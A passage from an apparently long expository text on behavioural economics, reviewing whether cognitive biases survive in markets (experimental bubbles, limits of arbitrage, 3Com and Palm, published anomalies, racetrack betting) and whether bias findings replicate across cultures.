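The story made both the traders' judgments and the prices less accurate. Investors usually encounter probabilities as part of a story about a company or a country, so this result counts against the view that laboratory biases come from dull, artificial puzzles.

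Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992), in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, analysed the Iowa Political Stock Market, where people traded shares whose value depended on the 1988 American presidential election. The traders showed substantial judgment biases on average, yet the market forecast the result better than opinion polls did. Forsythe and colleagues argue that prices depend on marginal traders, whose offers are close enough to the current price to move it, rather than on average traders. They found evidence that enough traders were free of bias to keep prices accurate.

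That shows what a minority of unbiased traders can achieve, but it is only one election, and polls are easy to beat. This is because polls record how people would vote today, and a trader can read the same poll and adjust for anything she expects to change before election day.

### When it pays to imitate a mistake

In all these examples, people who know the right answer have a reason to bet against those who don't. Fehr and Tyran argue that this condition is crucial, because in other situations people gain by copying a mistake they have noticed.

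Economists call actions strategic substitutes if one person doing more of something gives others a reason to do less of it, and strategic complements if it gives them a reason to do more. Buying shares can be a strategic substitute, because when a biased investor pays too much for a share, others may profit by selling it to her. Price increases can be strategic complements, because a company can often earn more by raising its prices when its competitors raise theirs, even if it knows that they have misjudged the market.

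An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 20% of people choose a number that is 10 too high because of a bias. The others know the correct number, but for every point by which the average is too high, it pays them to move their own choice by *s* points. The average error *A* is then

A = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × s × A

which gives A = 2 / (1 − 0.8s). If *s* is positive, the unbiased people imitate the error, and if it is negative, they offset it.

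| Response of the unbiased people | Their own departure from the correct number | Average error | Gap between biased and unbiased choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate (s = 0.9) | +6.4 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Ignore (s = 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Offset weakly (s = −0.9) | −1.0 | 1.2 | 11.0 |
| Offset strongly (s = −9) | −2.2 | 0.2 | 12.2 |

If a fifth of a group is biased and the others imitate them, the group's error is about 70% of what it would be if everyone were biased. The error almost disappears if the others strongly offset what the biased members do.

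The unbiased people choose whatever pays best, so the gap in the last column is also the distance between a biased person's choice and the best one. If most people imitate the error, that distance is small, so her mistake costs her little and she has little reason to notice it. If they offset the error, the same mistake costs her more. Fehr and Tyran therefore expect imitation to increase both the number of people who make mistakes and the effect of each mistake.

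Their own experiments concern money illusion, the tendency to confuse an amount of money with what it will buy. In a survey by Eldar Shafir, Peter Diamond and Amos Tversky, people compared Ann, who got a 2% raise when there was no inflation, with Barbara, who got a 5% raise when inflation was 4%. Ann's purchasing power rose by about twice as much as Barbara's, but 64% of respondents thought Barbara was happier.

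In a 2001 experiment, Fehr and Tyran put people in groups of four, and each person acted as a company choosing a price from 1 to 30. A table showed their earnings for each combination of their own price and the average price of the other three. When the others charged more, a person could usually earn more by charging more too. Halfway through, the researchers cut the supply of money in the experiment by two thirds and gave everyone new tables. The average price at which nobody would have a reason to change their own price fell from 18 to 6, but everyone could still earn as much in real terms as before.

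For some groups the table showed real earnings, and for others nominal earnings, which participants had to divide by the average price to get their real earnings. The best price was the same in both tables, so choosing it was equally easy, but the nominal table had bigger numbers when prices were high. For example, if the other participants charged 15 on average, the best choice earned 600 nominal points, or 40 real ones.

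In groups with the real table, prices fell to the new level fairly quickly. They fell very slowly in groups with the nominal table, even though the researchers had designed the task so that few players would confuse real and nominal earnings. A player who understood the table perfectly still had good reason to keep her price high if she expected the others to be confused.

Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, then compared groups in which it paid to follow the others' prices with groups in which it paid to do the opposite. Prices adjusted very slowly in the first kind of group and extremely quickly in the second. Where imitation paid, people expected prices to stay close to what they had been, while in the other groups they looked ahead and made more accurate predictions. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between two real industries, because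 the researchers controlled whether imitation paid. But these were small groups setting prices, and neither experiment shows how often it pays to imitate in financial markets.

### Bubbles in experimental markets

An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can sell it, or buy it in the hope of reselling it for even more. Schoenberg (2007), in *Beauty is in the Eye of the Other Beholders*, discusses Camerer and Fehr's proposal that well-informed investors will correct a wrong price in the first case and make it worse in the second.

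In 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams published the best-known experiments on this kind of price bubble. People traded a share that paid a random dividend after each round and became worthless after the last. If the average dividend is 24 cents and there are 15 rounds, the share is worth 15 × 24 cents, or $3.60, at the start and loses 24 cents of value each round. Everyone knew the possible dividends and the number of rounds, so nobody had secret information. Yet prices often rose far above the share's value and collapsed towards the end.

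These were double auctions, the same kind of market in which Gode and Sunder's random programs had done so well. Unlike those programs, a trader in a bubble can resell what she buys, so its value to her depends partly on what she thinks other people will pay.

A bubble can form even when traders know the value of the dividends. Marquardt, Noussair and Weber (2018) explain that rational expectations about such an asset require traders to work out the value of its future dividends and to assume that everyone else in the market uses this value. A trader who calculates the value correctly but doubts that others use it may reasonably pay $4 for a share worth $3 if she expects to sell it for $5 in the next round.

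*Heterogeneity of Beliefs and Trade in Experimental Asset Markets* supports this account. Traders who expected high prices bought more often and made higher bids, while those who expected low prices sold more often. A simulation that used only their stated beliefs reproduced the markets' price patterns well. Traders with more accurate expectations also earned more, as Friedman's argument requires. But their expectations were about prices, and during a bubble, a trader who correctly predicts another rise can earn more than one who sells as soon as the price exceeds the share's value. Money may then go to the traders who best predict others' mistakes, and they will not necessarily correct those mistakes.

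Bubbles usually shrink when the same people trade in the same market again, which suggests that inexperience is part of the cause. If so, finance professionals should do better than students. *Bubbles and Financial Professionals* (Weitzel et al., 2020) compared the two groups and found that professionals' prices stayed closer to the correct value than students' prices did. But professionals' markets also produced bubbles when traders had a lot of cash or received more during trading.

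If traders can't sell shares they don't own, optimists with plenty of cash can keep buying, while people who think the price is too high can do nothing more once they have sold their last share. Professional knowledge makes such sceptics more common, but they still face this limit.

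## Do biases show in the prices of real financial markets?

People who think a real share is overpriced can often sell it short, unlike the sceptics in many experimental markets. They borrow the share, sell it, and buy it back later to return it, and they profit if the price falls by more than the cost of borrowing. Yet some share prices have stayed plainly wrong for months. Researchers have also found hundreds of patterns in share returns that could result from biases. Many have faded over time, and it is hard to tell whether they ever reflected pricing mistakes.

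### Why an informed trader may fail to correct a price

*The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) starts with a trade that looks almost free of risk. Suppose a contract for the same German government bonds costs 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits 6,500 marks with the two exchanges as security. If both prices move to 242,500, she makes 2,500 marks on each contract.

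But the Frankfurt price may rise to 250,000 before the prices meet, and she then has to pay that exchange 5,000 marks at once. If she can keep making such payments, she will still profit when the prices meet. If she runs out of money first, she has to close the trade at a loss, even though she was right about the prices.

De Long, Shleifer and colleagues model this danger in *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (1990). Their noise traders have mistaken beliefs that change unpredictably, so a price that is too high today may be even higher when an informed trader who sold the asset short has to buy it back. Informed traders therefore bet less, and the price can stay far from the asset's value even when that value isn't in doubt. Noise traders can even earn more on average than informed ones because they hold more of the risk they create, so they needn't suffer the losses that Friedman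 expected to drive them out.

Most arbitrageurs also manage other people's money. Their investors can see a loss but often can't tell whether the manager was unlucky or incompetent, so withdrawing their money may be reasonable. Shleifer and Vishny use a model to show how this affects prices. The example below gives the model's numbers in millions of dollars.

An issue of bonds is worth $100 million, and everyone will eventually realise this. For now, pessimists will spend only $70 million on it. Arbitrage funds spend all of their $20 million, so the whole issue trades at $90 million. The pessimists then become gloomier and will spend only $60 million. If investors withdraw *w* dollars for every dollar the funds lose, the funds' remaining money *F* and the new price *P* are

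F = 20 − (1 + w) × 20 × (90 − P)/90

P = 60 + F

| What investors do for each dollar lost | Money in the funds | Price of the issue | Share of the issue that the funds hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it | $20.0m | $80.0m | 25% |
| Nothing | $17.1m | $77.1m | 22% |
| Withdraw another 20 cents | $16.4m | $76.4m | 21% |
| Withdraw another dollar | $12.0m | $72.0m | 17% |

In Shleifer and Vishny's own example, investors withdraw 20 cents for every dollar lost, which hardly affects the price. If investors withdraw a dollar for every dollar lost, the funds have to sell a quarter of their bonds, even though buying bonds at that point would bring a guaranteed profit of 39%, compared with 11% before the price fell.

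The model also qualifies Friedman's argument. Its arbitrageurs make money and improve prices on average, but they improve prices least when prices are furthest from their correct level.

Some real funds stop investors from withdrawing for a year or more, but Shleifer and Vishny reply that lenders can often demand repayment sooner than investors can. Outsiders with fresh money could also buy what the funds are selling, but Shleifer and Vishny argue that outsiders rarely know a specialised market well enough to do so.

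If risk keeps arbitrageurs away, patterns that look like mispricing should be strongest in the shares that are riskiest to bet on. Brav, Heaton and Li (2010), in *The limits of the limits of arbitrage*, tested this with shares whose prices vary a lot for company-specific reasons. They found strong support for this prediction among shares that seemed overvalued and none among shares that seemed undervalued. Short selling may partly explain the difference, since a trader has to borrow an overvalued share to bet against it but can buy an undervalued one.

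### 3Com and Palm

*Can the Market Add and Subtract?* (Lamont and Thaler, 2003) studied companies that owned most of another listed company, to find prices that were clearly wrong. The best-known was 3Com, a profitable computer network maker that owned Palm, which made hand-held computers. On 2 March 2000, 3Com sold about 5% of Palm to the public. It said it would give the rest to its own shareholders before the end of the year, at about 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share.

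A 3Com share therefore had to be worth at least 1.525 Palm shares. It should have been worth more, because 3Com had its own business and over $10 a share in cash and securities. Palm closed its first day of trading at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have cost at least $145. Instead, it fell from $104.13 to $81.81. The implied value of everything 3Com owned apart from Palm was

$81.81 − 1.525 × $95.06 ≈ −$63 per share

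For the whole company, this came to about minus $22 billion. Newspapers pointed out the discrepancy the next day, but the implied value stayed negative for more than two months. It became positive when 3Com announced the tax authorities' approval of the plan and a date for handing over the shares.

The obvious trade was to buy 3Com and sell Palm short, but few people could find Palm shares to borrow. Many of the brokers and institutions that held the shares had agreed not to lend them straight away. Short sales rose from 19% of the publicly traded Palm shares at the first monthly count to a peak of 148% in July. They could exceed 100% because the buyer of a borrowed share can lend it again. The price gap closed as short sales increased.

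Traders could also bet against Palm with options, which give the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, but this was expensive. On 17 March, when a Palm share cost $55.25, a trader who used options to sell one in November got the equivalent of only $39.12. Using the prices of six-month options to value Palm, Lamont and Thaler calculated that the rest of 3Com was worth a positive $1.56 a share. They conclude that traders could not have made much money from the error, although Lamont made some profit from brief opportunities of this kind.

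Short-selling costs explain why nobody corrected the price, but not why anyone bought Palm at that price. Some buyers may have planned to resell quickly, as traders do in laboratory bubbles. About 19% of the tradable Palm shares changed hands each day in the first weeks, compared with less than 5% of 3Com's. Others may not have known that they could get Palm more cheaply by buying 3Com. Lamont and Thaler call all such buyers irrational "for lack of a better word", and the prices don't show which bias, if any, the buyers had.

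Lamont and Thaler found 18 American companies that announced similar plans between 1996 and 2000. In six cases, including 3Com's, the parent company's share price clearly implied a negative value for everything it owned apart from its stake in the subsidiary. All six subsidiaries were technology companies.

Most large companies' shares are easy to borrow, so such extreme errors may be rare. Lamont and Thaler are more pessimistic, arguing that if prices can be wrong even when checking them only takes multiplying by 1.5, we should doubt prices that are much harder to check. That is a good reason not to assume that arbitrage always works, but we can't tell from six companies in the internet boom how wrong other share prices are.

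### Royal Dutch and Shell

Twin shares give another way to test a price without estimating what a company is worth. For many years Royal Dutch and Shell were separately traded shares in the same firm, and Kenneth Froot and Emil Dabora (1999) showed that their prices seemed inconsistent with each other. Lamont and Thaler report that Royal Dutch, which belonged to the S&P 500 index of large American-listed companies, traded at a premium to Shell, which didn't. Funds that copied the index had to buy Royal Dutch even though Shell was cheaper.

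An arbitrageur could buy Shell and sell Royal Dutch short. But unlike 3Com, the firm had not promised to exchange one share for the other on a known date, so the gap could widen for as long as she held the position. De Long and colleagues describe this risk. If index funds caused the premium, it came from a rule about what the funds had to hold rather than from a mistake in anyone's judgment.

### The joint-hypothesis problem

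Most shares have no twin to compare prices with, so researchers test whether they are priced correctly by looking at later returns. An underpriced share should earn more than it would if it were priced correctly. But riskier shares also earn higher returns, because investors want compensation for the risk. Testing market efficiency therefore requires a model of how much return investors require for each risk.

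Suppose a group of shares returns 11% a year and an asset-pricing model predicts 8%. Investors may have underpriced the shares, or the model may have left out a risk that accounts for the other three percentage points. The returns alone can't show which. The economist Eugene Fama called this the joint-hypothesis problem, and Lamont and Thaler quote his 1991 conclusion that "market efficiency per se is not testable".

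For this reason, researchers disagree about why value shares, which are cheap relative to the company's assets or profits, have done better on average than growth shares. Some economists think that investors get carried away by exciting growth companies and pay too much for their shares. Fama and Kenneth French have argued that value shares return more because they are riskier. The 3Com case isn't open to this dispute, because a difference in risk can't explain why a 3Com share sold for less than the 1.5 Palm shares that came with it.

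In *Market Efficiency, Long-Term Returns, and Behavioral Finance*, Fama (1998) also questioned whether anomalies, which are returns that a standard model of risk doesn't predict, are real patterns. He reviewed earlier studies and found that investors seemed to overreact to news about as often as they underreacted, as one would expect if the anomalies were due to chance. Many anomalies also disappeared when researchers measured returns in another reasonable way.

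The even split is weaker evidence than the fragility, because different biases could push prices in opposite directions. An investor who anchors on last month's price may react too little to news, while one who expects a few good years to continue may react too much. But the theory then cannot be refuted unless its supporters say in advance when each reaction will occur. Fama credited two behavioural models with making testable predictions, but pointed out that they worked well on the anomalies they were built to explain and badly on others. Both predicted that unusually good or bad long-term returns before an event would reverse afterwards, but such returns continued about as often as they reversed.

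### What happens to anomalies after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors of share returns and separated two reasons they might weaken. A predictor that arose by chance should weaken as soon as researchers look at new data, while one that came from investors' mistakes should weaken when other traders learn of it and begin to exploit it.

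McLean and Pontiff found that returns on published trading strategies were 26% lower between the end of the original data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 1% a month in the original study would earn 0.74% a month in the first period and 0.42% in the second. They treat the 26% as the most that chance findings could explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders who had learned of the research. Returns stayed higher for strategies concentrated in shares that were risky and hard to trade, as we would expect if traders were correcting pricing mistakes where they could.

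Other work makes it less certain that publication caused the decline. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2024), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, searched 29,000 accounting ratios for ones that had predicted returns in the past. About half of their predictive power remained in later data, much the same as for published predictors, although few of these ratios can have appeared in a paper. They also found that published predictors attributed to risk did worse in later data than the rest. This counts against at least some of those explanations, because compensation for a real risk should persist as long as investors have to bear it. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* (2025) adds that changes in volatility, trading costs or the shares in the sample can also make returns decline.

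Anomalies have nearly disappeared among larger companies in the United States. *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examines about 200 published anomalies. For each, it calculates the return from buying the shares that should do well and selling short those that should do badly. The table gives the median return per month before trading costs. The larger companies are roughly the 3,000 biggest, which make up 90% of the market's value.

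| Period | All shares | Larger companies only |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2005 | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| From 2006 | 0.19% | 0.07% |

Even the 0.07% may be mostly luck. If none of the 200 anomalies had a real return, some would still look profitable by chance. Among larger companies after 2005, the anomalies' returns varied only slightly more than they would by chance. After Chen and Welch adjusted for luck, their estimate of the best anomaly's return fell from 0.66% a month to 0.06%. Two thirds of the anomalies still had positive returns, so a little predictability may remain, but trading costs would probably cancel it out.

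Chen and Welch conclude that the anomalies were real but that traders have largely removed them from the shares that big investors can buy. Their comparison of periods doesn't separate the effect of publication from that of cheaper and faster trading after 2001. They also tested only the standard version of each strategy, and more complicated combinations may still work.

Anomalies that persist after publication may be less useful to investors than they look. Gonçalves, Loudis and Ogden (2025), in *Out-of-Sample Alphas Post-Publication*, found that 177 anomalies, on average, still earned higher returns after publication than a standard risk model predicted. To benefit, however, an investor had to decide how to split money between the anomaly and the rest of the market, and the best split was clear only in hindsight. When Gonçalves and colleagues chose the split using only data from before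 publication, the average benefit was close to zero.

Investors could do better by trading on many anomalies together and using methods that guard against overconfident estimates. But in Gonçalves and colleagues' model, these investors wouldn't trade enough to remove the anomalies completely. A pattern can therefore persist in prices for years even if people who read about it can't easily profit from it.

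### Long shots at the racetrack

Horse races avoid the joint-hypothesis problem in a different way, because each race soon has a known result. Researchers can take thousands of horses with the same odds and count how many won. They have long found that gamblers bet too much on long shots, the horses least likely to win, and too little on favourites. A hypothetical $1 bet that pays $50 if a long shot wins would be fair, ignoring the track's cut, if the horse had a 2% chance. If such horses win only 1% of the time, gamblers get back an average of 50 cents per dollar bet.

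Betting on long shots is a mistake only if gamblers misjudge the chances. They might instead know the true odds and accept lower returns because they enjoy taking a large risk. *Explaining the Favorite-Long Shot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) tested both explanations by checking which account of bets on the winner could also explain more complicated bets, such as those on the first two or three horses.

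Such bets help separate a love of risk from misjudged odds. Suppose a bet pays only if two independent events both happen, each with a 10% chance, so the true chance of winning is 1%. A gambler who loves risk but knows the odds should value this bet like any other 1% chance of the same prize. One who treats each 10% chance as 15% will act as if the bet had a 2.25% chance of winning, because his errors multiply.

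Using a large set of horse-racing data, Snowberg and Wolfers found that misjudged probabilities explained betting prices better than a love of risk did. This matches prospect theory, which holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. It also links a market price to a laboratory bias more directly than the 3Com case does. But people who bet on horses have chosen to gamble, so the result doesn't show that buyers of shares or insurance make errors of the same size.

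Knowing about the bias isn't enough to make a profit, either, because racetracks keep part of the money that people bet. Someone who backs only favourites may lose less than other gamblers but still lose money.

### Hard to beat and still wrong

Lamont and Thaler distinguish two claims that people often combine under the name of market efficiency. The first is that investors can't easily earn more than the return their risk deserves, and the second is that prices equal what assets are really worth. The second claim implies the first, but prices can be wrong and still be hard to beat. Palm's price, for example, was far too high, yet most investors had no cheap way to profit from the error.

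The evidence for the weaker claim is good, at least for large American companies in recent decades, although the fund managers described earlier did choose purchases that beat their benchmark. The evidence on whether prices are right is much less conclusive, because researchers can rarely check a price without assuming a model of risk. The cases where they can, such as twin shares, are unusual.

Which claim matters depends on how someone uses the price. A saver deciding whether to pay for a stock picker mainly needs to know whether prices are hard to beat. Someone who uses a price as a forecast, for example by treating interest rates as evidence about AI, needs the price to be right. Wrong prices can also harm the wider economy, because a company with overpriced shares can raise money too cheaply and spend it on projects that aren't worth the cost.

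### Decisions that nobody can trade against

A market can correct a bias only if people can bet against it, and for most of the decisions in the earlier sections they can't. A lawyer who noticed that asylum judges tend to alternate their decisions would have no market in which to bet on the next ruling. A critic of a failing loan programme may be able to bet against the companies that depend on it, but her profit wouldn't change how legislators vote.

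A market can sometimes supply a useful forecast for such decisions, as the Iowa election market did for the 1988 election, but the people in charge can ignore it. A trader who ignores good information may lose money to someone who uses it, but a minister can ignore it and keep the power to decide until voters or colleagues remove her.

Other people can correct these decisions through appeals, audits and second opinions, which work by persuasion rather than trading. If a heart patient suspects that his surgeon gave too much weight to his having just turned 80, he can see another surgeon. But he has to suspect the problem first, and the second surgeon may have the same bias.

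## Do the findings hold outside Western, educated samples?

Nearly all the judges, surgeons, golfers and fund managers in the studies described so far worked in rich Western countries. The Indian loan officers and the students in Nairobi were exceptions. The Nairobi students solved base-rate problems stated in percentages about as rarely as students in Salzburg. Researchers have repeated tests of choice in many countries and found most biases in the same direction almost everywhere, though their size varied. But many of the participants in those tests were university graduates. A study of hunter-gatherers found one group that showed no endowment effect.

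### The WEIRD critique

Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010), in *The weirdest people in the world?*, argue that behavioural scientists make claims about all humans after studying a small and unusual group. They cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007 in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have 12% of the world's population. In one of these journals, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of undergraduates taking psychology courses.

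Henrich and colleagues looked for experiments that had compared populations, to see whether findings from a narrow sample apply elsewhere. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers in the Kalahari showed no sign of the illusion. In the ultimatum game, people in industrialised societies typically offer 40% to 50% of the money and often refuse offers below about 30%. In some small-scale societies, people made low offers and the other players accepted them. Participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies were often at or near one end of the range, which would make them a particularly poor group to generalise from.

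Most of this evidence is about perception, fairness, moral reasoning, styles of thinking and how people see themselves, and very little concerns errors such as anchoring or base-rate neglect. Choices about risk and delay take up roughly a paragraph. Two samples from industrialised societies avoided risk when they stood to gain money, while two from small-scale societies sought it. The Tsimane, who forage and farm in the Bolivian Amazon, discounted future rewards ten times as steeply as WEIRD participants. Henrich and colleagues add that when a study compares only two or so samples, nobody can tell which one is unusual.

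Researchers have more evidence on biases in social judgment. Americans tend to explain people's behaviour by their character, even when circumstances forced that behaviour, and East Asians do this less. Westerners also tend to rate themselves too favourably. In one American study, 94% of professors rated themselves better than average. This tendency is weaker in many other places, and in East Asia it is often absent or reversed.

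Henrich and colleagues expect humans everywhere to share a great deal, but they argue that researchers can't know what people share without testing it. That is a good reason to repeat bias experiments in other countries, though their review gives little indication of what those experiments would find.

### Prospect theory in 19 countries

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri (2020) and an international team repeated 17 of the 20 questions that Kahneman and Tversky used in 1979 to introduce prospect theory. The 4,098 participants, in 19 countries (counting Hong Kong separately), answered online in 13 languages. Each question was a choice between two options, such as a certain sum and a larger but uncertain one.

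Kahneman and Tversky based their case on 13 pairs of questions like Allais's, where people's two answers are inconsistent under expected utility theory. When Ruggeri's team combined the data from all the countries, 12 of the 13 pairs showed the same pattern as in 1979. Ten showed it in every country.

The other three pairs tested the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. One pair failed almost everywhere. Participants split about evenly on both of its questions, so they had no preference to reverse.

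The table gives the results for nine of the countries, with the share of participants who had been to university.

| Country | Participants | University-educated | Pairs that replicated, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 259 | 86% | 13 |
| Australia | 282 | 77% | 13 |
| Hong Kong | 160 | 71% | 13 |
| Italy | 301 | 45% | 12 |
| Sweden | 139 | 42% | 12 |
| Germany | 327 | 67% | 11 |
| United States | 243 | 62% | 11 |
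| Bulgaria | 127 | 82% | 10 |
| Chile | 145 | 64% | 10 |

The failures weren't concentrated outside the West. All 13 pairs replicated in mainland China and Hong Kong, but only 11 did in the United States. A difference of one or two pairs means little, because a real effect can miss significance by chance in a sample of this size. Recruitment may also have contributed to the difference, since paid participants showed a weaker reflection effect than volunteers and 86% of the American sample was paid.

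The effects were therefore very stable in direction but not in size. On every question, the strength of people's preferences varied between countries by more than chance would explain. About 77% of the effects on single questions were also smaller than in 1979. That shrinkage may have nothing to do with culture, because the original samples, from Israel, Sweden and the United States, had at most 141 people per question, and striking results from small samples often shrink when someone repeats the test.

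Many individuals didn't show the biases, even in countries where the biases appeared overall. On average, 47% of people gave a pair of answers that fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory, 44% gave a pair that fitted both, and 9% gave a pair that fitted neither.

The study's sample limits its value as a test of the WEIRD critique. Sixteen of the 19 countries are the United States, Australia or European countries, and none of the 19 is in Africa or South Asia. Two thirds of the participants had been to university.

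### Attitudes to risk in 30 countries

In *All over the map*, L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) measured risk preferences in more detail, with 2,939 people in 30 countries. They estimated how strongly two features of prospect theory, reference-dependence and likelihood-dependence, affected people's choices. Reference-dependence means that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point rather than by their total wealth. Likelihood-dependence means that their attitude to risk changes with the probabilities. For example, someone might buy a lottery ticket but refuse a favourable bet on a coin toss.

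Both features were important in every country, but their strength differed systematically between Western and non-Western countries. L'Haridon and Vieider also found that people in poorer countries were, on average, substantially more willing to take risks. Willingness to take risks isn't in itself a bias, since a person can like risk and still choose consistently.

The *Supplement to “All over the map”* compares each country with a baseline country, and some of the differences were large. Estimated loss aversion in Cambodia was 0.90 higher than the baseline, while the estimates for Australia, Belgium and Brazil were all within 0.13 of it. The choices in Cambodia also contained much more random error than those in the other three countries. This makes the comparison harder to interpret, because people who misunderstand some of the questions can appear to have unusual preferences.

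### Waiting for money in 61 countries

Delay discounting means valuing a reward less because it comes later. How steeply people discount depends partly on taste and circumstances, but some patterns of choice don't fit any single discount rate. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) tested five such patterns with 13,629 people in 61 countries.

One pattern is the magnitude effect, in which a person takes $500 now over $550 in a year but would wait a year for $5,500 rather than take $5,000 now. Another is an asymmetry between gains and losses. The same person would rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year, although someone who finds a 10% return too small to wait for should prefer to delay a payment that grows by only 10%.

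Ruggeri and colleagues found these inconsistencies at similar rates across a diverse sample. People on lower incomes didn't differ significantly from others, but choices did vary with economic inequality and people's wider financial circumstances.

These tests are more informative about bias than a simple measure of patience. With inflation at 10%, $550 in a year will buy what $500 buys today. Someone who sees a one in ten chance that the later payment will never arrive should value it at no more than $495. A preference for money now may therefore be sensible in a country with high inflation or unreliable institutions. Neither problem explains the magnitude effect, though, because inflation reduces the value of $550 and $5,500 by the same proportion.

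Average patience differs much more clearly between countries. *Universal time preference* combines several datasets and finds that people are generally most patient in English-speaking countries and in Central and Northern Europe. The causes are less clear. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* describes a survey by Wang and colleagues of students in 45 countries. Discounting varied widely but had little or no correlation with national income, inflation or interest rates. It was more closely related to how people in each culture thought about time and the future.

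### Many Labs 2

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2018) covered a much wider range of psychological findings, only some of which were biases. It repeated 28 published experiments with 15,305 people in 36 countries and territories, running each experiment in about half of its 125 samples. Fifteen of the 28 experiments produced a significant effect in the original direction.

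Klein and colleagues then compared samples from more and less WEIRD cultures and found little difference in the size of the effects. The results depended more on which experiment they repeated than on where they repeated it. An effect that was strong in one place was usually strong elsewhere, and one that failed usually failed everywhere.

This is reassuring, but it has the same weakness as Kertzer's comparisons of elites and the public: the 13 experiments that failed may make cultures look more alike than they are. The comparison also scored whole countries on traits such as wealth and democracy, so students at a good university in a poor country would count as less WEIRD even if they had a great deal in common with students in Boston.

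### An endowment effect that appeared with tourists

The Hadza of northern Tanzania are hunter-gatherers who live in small camps and move every few weeks. They own little besides clothes, knives and bows, and they share nearly all their food. Some camps are near the village of Mangola, where tourists come to watch them hunt and to buy bows and arrows. Other camps are hard to reach, and tourists rarely visit them.

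Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues (2014), in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect*, gave 91 Hadza adults one of two packets of biscuits and offered to swap it for the other. They did the same with two lighters. They assigned the objects at random, so half of the people would be expected to swap if ownership had no effect, as in the experiments with mugs and chocolate.

People swapped 53% of the time in the remote camps (95% confidence interval 43% to 64%) but only 25% of the time in the camps near Mangola (16% to 34%). The remote group therefore showed no endowment effect, while the group near Mangola showed a strong one.

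The result is unlikely to have arisen because people who are attached to their possessions moved closer to the village. Because the remote group had no bias on average, nearly every biased person would have had to leave it. Apicella and colleagues also had friendship data from an earlier study, in which only 3.8% of friendships linked the camps near Mangola with those on the far side of the lake. This suggests that few people had moved. Unfamiliarity with the objects does not seem to explain the result either, since people in both areas valued biscuits and lighters, and results were similar for both objects.

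Good manners are another possible explanation. According to the *Online Appendix to Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2013), Apicella presented the objects as gifts on her last day in each camp, and people who have dealt with many tourists may think it rude to hand a gift back. In one version, however, participants watched a coin toss decide which object was theirs and didn't hold it before choosing. The gap between the groups was 21 percentage points in this version and 32 in the other, so manners may account for part of the gap but probably not all of it. The participants came from only eight camps, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

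Apicella and colleagues warn against concluding that markets cause the endowment effect. The Hadza near Mangola had also seen new goods, received payment for work and watched how Westerners behave, and the data can't separate these influences. Market experience also can't simply strengthen the effect, since List's most experienced card dealers showed little or none. Perhaps people learn to think of objects as their own when they trade a little, and become more willing to part with them after trading a lot.

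Sharing may matter as much as trade. If a Hadza has two knives, someone will soon demand one, so there is little point in growing attached to it. In a 2010 study that Apicella and colleagues cite, William Maddux and others found a weaker endowment effect in students of East Asian descent than in students of Western descent. Prompting people to think of themselves as part of a group also weakened it.

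### Overconfidence in China, Japan and the United States

From the late 1980s, the psychologist J. Frank Yates and his colleagues compared overconfidence in several countries. Participants answered general-knowledge questions and stated how likely each answer was to be right. Chinese participants were typically more overconfident than Americans, but Japanese participants weren't.

This is compatible with the finding that East Asians rate themselves less favourably than Westerners do, because the two findings concern different judgments. A person can rate herself a below-average driver and still be far too sure which of two rivers is longer. The difference between China and Japan also shows that treating East Asia as one culture can be misleading.

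### Translated questions and unfamiliar tests

Researchers who compare countries have to make sure participants are answering the same question. Small differences in translation matter especially for framing effects, which depend on the choice between near-synonyms. If speakers of one language take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200" and speakers of another take it to mean "exactly 200", the size of the framing effect may differ even if both groups judge risks the same way.

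Researchers also have to convert sums of money between countries. *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future* treated 2,000 Kenyan shillings as equivalent to $100 in the United States because the two sums had about the same purchasing power. But $100 worth of goods means more to a person who earns less. The size of the stakes can strongly affect attitudes to risk, so some of the differences between rich and poor countries may arise because the stakes were larger relative to poorer participants' incomes.

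Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, accept that psychologists recruit too narrowly but warn that some experiments are strange as well. They argue that people in different societies may play economic games differently because they understand the situation differently, even if their minds are not deeply different. A player who receives money from an anonymous stranger might see it as a windfall, a gift or an attempt to put her in debt.

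Confusion can make a bias look either smaller or larger. In the disease problem, the change of wording moved citizens' choices by 35 percentage points. Suppose that in another country 30% of participants misunderstand the problem and choose at random, while the rest respond exactly as those citizens did. The measured effect will be

0.70 × 35 + 0.30 × 0 = 24.5 points

If some participants in one country misunderstand the questions and guess, a researcher might report that framing effects are 30% weaker there. The same confusion would increase wrong answers on the mammography problem, because someone who guesses will almost never give the correct answer of 7.8%. Weaker framing effects and more base-rate errors in one country may therefore reflect only how well people understood the test.

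Convenience sampling can also have the opposite effect and make countries look too similar. People who answer online surveys need internet access and usually some schooling. In Ruggeri's 2020 study, the Chinese sample included a larger share of graduates than the American sample. In Wang's survey of 45 countries, the non-Western participants were studying economics or business, so many of them may have learned how economists think about interest rates.

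### Education and numeracy within countries

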